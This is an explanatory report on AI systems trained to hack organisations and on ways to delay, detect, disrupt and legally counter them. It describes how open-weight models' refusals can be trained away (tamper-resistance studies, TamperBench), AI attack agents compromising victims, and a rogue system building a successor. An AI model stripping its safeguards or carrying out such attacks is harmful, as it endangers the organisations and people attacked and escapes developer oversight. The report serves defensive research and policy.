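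A state that trained an AI to compromise organisations wouldn't announce it, and outsiders might not recognise it. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Symantec's decoy catches attackers who look for other people's models, but a group with its own model doesn't need to look. Investigators at a victim's company see the attacker's commands, but not the weights of the model that produced them. Even showing that an attack used AI is difficult, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which describes one case as unusual because the attackers' development framework had been left on a device.

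The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has a purpose-trained attacker. To use invented numbers, if ten states each had one and outsiders had a 5% chance of identifying any one of them, there would still be a 60% chance that nobody had identified any (0.95¹⁰). The lack of reports is stronger evidence about criminals, because they advertise what they sell and make careless mistakes, such as leaving a server open to the internet. A criminal group with a purpose-trained attacker that clearly beat Claude would have an obvious reason to rent it out, and researchers who follow these markets would probably have heard about it.

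There are a few hints of more specialised work. Google found that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* adds that groups linked to China and North Korea have shown significant interest in using AI to find flaws, and that Google's researchers had seen specialised datasets of vulnerabilities in use. A group could train a model on such a dataset, or simply give the data to a general model to consult as it works, much as GTG-10007's agents did with their own store of knowledge.

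## What could prevent or stop such a system?

Most safeguards on a general assistant depend on the developer seeing each request, so they don't apply to the criminal group in the hypothetical case if it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. The model's refusals come with the weights, but the group can train them away. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls don't apply once the weights are open. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded.

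Stopping the group is therefore up to other people, such as those who guard the strongest models, repair software, defend networks or rent out computers. Ee and colleagues sort the possible measures by whether they aim to delay the spread of capable systems, defend likely targets, detect attacks or disrupt attacks under way. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, and many of those they discuss are untested.

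### Delay

The most direct way to get a leading model is to steal its weights. Ee and colleagues cite RAND research that identified 38 ways of attacking a company's weights and proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand top state hackers. One of the simpler protections is a cap on how much data can leave a data centre. If a model takes up one terabyte and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, copying it out would take 100 days, and the developer might have replaced it by then. A cap is much less useful for protecting scaffolds and training data, which are far smaller.

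Developers can also give defenders a new model before releasing it to anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, many of which maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did not release the model publicly because nobody had yet developed strong enough safeguards against misuse.

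This head start is short. On AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports the security vendor Tuskira's estimate that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and companies installing the fix. A defender who finds a flaw in the first week of the head start probably has time to fix it before attackers can download a similar model, but one who finds it in the third month may not.

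Delay also slows the easiest way for an attacker to improve, which is to wait for a better model. It does not affect models the attacker already has.

#### Can open weights resist harmful training?

A developer could publish weights that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Researchers call this *tamper resistance*, and early claims for it didn't hold up well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to survive rigorous attempts to undo it, and claimed the safeguard could withstand up to 5,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another using models the original researchers had released. Small changes to the tests, such as repeating them with different random choices, made both defences fail.

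Qi and colleagues didn't conclude that tamper resistance is impossible. They wanted researchers to specify which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as manufacturers do with safes. One rating for home safes means an expert with common tools would need more than 15 minutes to get in.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps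 of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

This is the best result so far, but it may not carry over to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues tested only knowledge of biology, using multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and an attacking agent could come across such information because it spends much of its time reading. Filtering out knowledge of software flaws could also make a model worse at repairing them.

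O'Brien and colleagues think the main expense in undoing their filter would be good training data rather than computing time. They mention that one set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test materials cost over $200,000 to produce. A hacking group has an advantage because a model that practises on imitation companies generates its own training data, though the model would still need enough skill to succeed sometimes.

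*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had other defences added. After the most effective tampering, all 21 scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means full and convincing compliance with harmful requests, and they kept most of their general ability. These scores measure willingness to help, so they don't show whether tampering would make a model better at hacking.

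Developers seldom publish worst-case retraining tests of their own models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described tamper resistance as promising but hard to make robust. For now, tamper resistance might raise a group's costs but probably wouldn't stop a determined one.

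### Defend

A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maintainers. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68%. Ee and colleagues report that each task took 45 minutes and cost $152 on average.

Real software has been harder to repair, except where the people looking for flaws also control the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

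Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have moved much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this figure can't include those still unpatched. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

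Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, up from the 202 VulnCheck had counted two months earlier. His count is far lower than Anthropic's, which may be partly because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

| What is counted | Total | Fixed | Share fixed |
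|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported by May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws reported by November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Valid, unique flaws in the public ledger | 5,276 | 217 | 4% |
| All candidate flaws, before anyone checked them | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The last row makes the programme look worse than it is, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any checking. The second row is the fairest measure of how often a report leads to a repair, although it relies on Anthropic's own count. By that measure, seven out of eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

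The reports vary in quality. Outside firms confirmed about 90% of the serious flaws they checked for Anthropic in the spring. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details, which left outsiders little they could check.

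Good reports take time too, since someone has to reproduce the flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that security messages to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical projects in which 11 had only one or two maintainers.

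Governments and companies have started to pay for more help. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* describes a $5 billion IBM and Red Hat project that is meant to involve 20,000 engineers. These efforts address the right problem, because AI has made flaws much easier to find but people still do most of the checking.

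#### Why hospitals and small utilities lag

A patch protects an organisation only after someone there installs it. Kumari explains in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* that each organisation has to find out which of its systems use the faulty component, test the fix and then deploy it. Tuskira estimates that testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software components and longer for those that are regulated or built into equipment.

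Using AI to find more flaws does little for a hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches. Hospitals can't switch off their medical systems whenever a patch arrives, and water and power companies have to keep their services running. Many of these organisations also use old software and have few security staff. Ee and colleagues add that such organisations can't pay much, so security companies have little reason to design tools for them.

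Ee and colleagues cite 2024 industry figures in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers started using newly published flaws after five days on average. If organisations fixed the same share of the remaining flaws each day, about 94% would still be unfixed on the fifth day. To fix half by then, they would have to work eleven times as fast.

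Faster repair also reduces what an attacker gains from experience, because a lesson about a vulnerable product loses its value once most organisations have installed the fix.

### Detect

An attacker running a private model still leaves traces on the networks it attacks. Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, propose five ways to make AI attackers easier to notice:

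- AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry a digital credential that is hard to forge, giving operators a record of which agents contacted them.
- Defenders would set up decoy systems, or *honeypots*, designed to attract AI attackers and show how they work.
- AI would sort through security alerts and pick out the ones that people should read.
- AI companies would report attacks in a standard format, so that others could act on the reports quickly.
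- A new organisation would bring AI and cloud companies together to share warnings and coordinate their response.

The last two would help least against a group that runs its own model, though a cloud company might notice something if the group rented machines.

Most of these ideas are untested as defences against AI attackers. Decoys have the most supporting evidence, including Symantec's capture of an attack agent's full instructions. Ee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autonomous attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. That was a laboratory result, and newer models may be harder to fool.

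Decoys could also interfere with learning, because a convincing decoy makes a failed attack look successful. If the group then trains its model on the record of that attack, the training rewards the actions that led the model into the trap.

Sorting alerts matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, and 10 come from a real attack. A system that passes on 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones would leave staff with 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones. A small team could read all of these, but nobody could carefully read 10,000. If the system passed on 10% of the false alerts instead, staff would have to search about 1,000 alerts to find the same 9.

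Earlier detection gives an attacker fewer failures to learn from. The earlier example assumed an attacker with a 5% chance of success per try. If the chance that a failure ends the campaign rose from 20% to 40%, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would fall from 21% to 12%, and the average campaign would shorten from about four attempts to just over two. If the victim shares what it found, other organisations can also block the same method before the attacker tries it on them.

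### Disrupt

Once defenders notice an attack, they can try to cut off what the attacker depends on. If the attacker uses a closed model, the developer can close the attacker's accounts. Anthropic took about ten days to deal with GTG-1002 this way. A group using a private model has no such accounts, so defenders have to target its computers, money and network connections.

Cloud companies could do more to find out who their customers are. According to Ee and colleagues, even the major ones mostly check that a customer can pay. With better checks, a company could refuse suspicious customers, slow down their machines or close their accounts. Ee and colleagues also suggest that payment companies let only registered AI agents open accounts or make large transfers, with similar rules for exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Nobody seems to have measured how much either idea would reduce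 attacks.

Controls on computing power would matter most for large-scale training, because only a few companies can supply the connected chips it needs. Such controls could therefore stop a rogue system from building a powerful successor, but they would do little to prevent a small specialist model like the one Normann and colleagues trained.

Police and courts can also act against the machines used in an attack. Ee and colleagues describe a case in which the US Justice Department obtained a warrant and removed malicious software from hundreds of victims' computers. This is harder when the machines are in several countries, because each country may have to agree. More drastic measures, such as disconnecting large parts of the internet, could hurt far more people than the attack itself.

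A shutdown can end the current attack and, if the group loses the server that holds its notes and records, also erase whatever it had learned but not copied elsewhere. Published proposals rarely discuss this benefit, although it could matter a lot against a system that improves from one victim to the next.

### What the law covers

In some countries, training an AI to break into organisations can be a crime before it attacks anyone, while in others the law mainly applies once someone uses the AI to attack or tries to.

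The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors used against Morris, covers unauthorised access and damage to computers, along with attempts and conspiracies. It doesn't generally ban making a hacking tool. Someone who trained a model alone, using only imitation companies on their own machines, would probably not break this law. But the members of the hypothetical group have agreed to attack real companies, so prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy while the model was still in training.

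In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or adapt an article, including a program or data, intending that someone will use it to commit a hacking offence. Model weights are data, so the section probably covers them, although no well-known case seems to have tested this. A 2013 EU directive similarly requires member states to criminalise producing programs designed mainly for attacks, if the maker intends them for that use. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, has a comparable rule, with an exception for authorised testing.

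These laws have to depend on intent, because a penetration-testing company might train an almost identical model for its clients. Intent is hard to prove while the model is on a private server and hasn't attacked anyone. A developer that publishes a general open-weight model would normally not be committing these offences, because it doesn't intend the model for crime. But the EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights.

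Criminal law is a much weaker obstacle to a state that trains such a system for its own agencies. Ee and colleagues doubt that governments would agree to ban HACCAs, partly because governments would want to use them for spying. The researchers instead recommend rules on use, such as keeping these systems away from civilian infrastructure and requiring senior officials to approve risky operations.

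### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders eventually, because developers will be able to find and fix flaws before they release software. Defenders also have advantages that attackers can't easily copy. They have the source code, they can test an exact replica of their own network, and they can protect millions of users with one patch. This view depends on AI finding most of the flaws an attacker could find, and on people installing the fixes.

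The opposing view is that attackers can use AI sooner and with less care. A bank has to make sure that an automated repair won't stop its payments, while a criminal can run an unreliable agent against a hundred companies and ignore the failures. An attacker also needs only one way in. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in a product, and an attacker's model finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one of them is still open is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. Defenders may therefore get little protection until they have fixed nearly all the flaws.

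The evidence from repair programmes so far supports both sides. Mozilla's results suggest that a well-staffed developer can use AI to repair a large product quickly, while the open-source figures show that repair is slower when a few volunteers have to do the work. Garrity notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws that Anthropic's programme has published. This might mean that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, or that private reporting gave people time to fix them first.

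Better code also can't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. Protection against that depends more on ordinary measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity and keeping and reviewing logs.

Ee and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage at first, especially over organisations with old systems and small budgets, and think the balance could later shift towards defenders. The two periods may overlap. A large bank could become harder to break into in the same year that a small hospital becomes easier, and an attacker that doesn't care which organisation it compromises will target the hospital.
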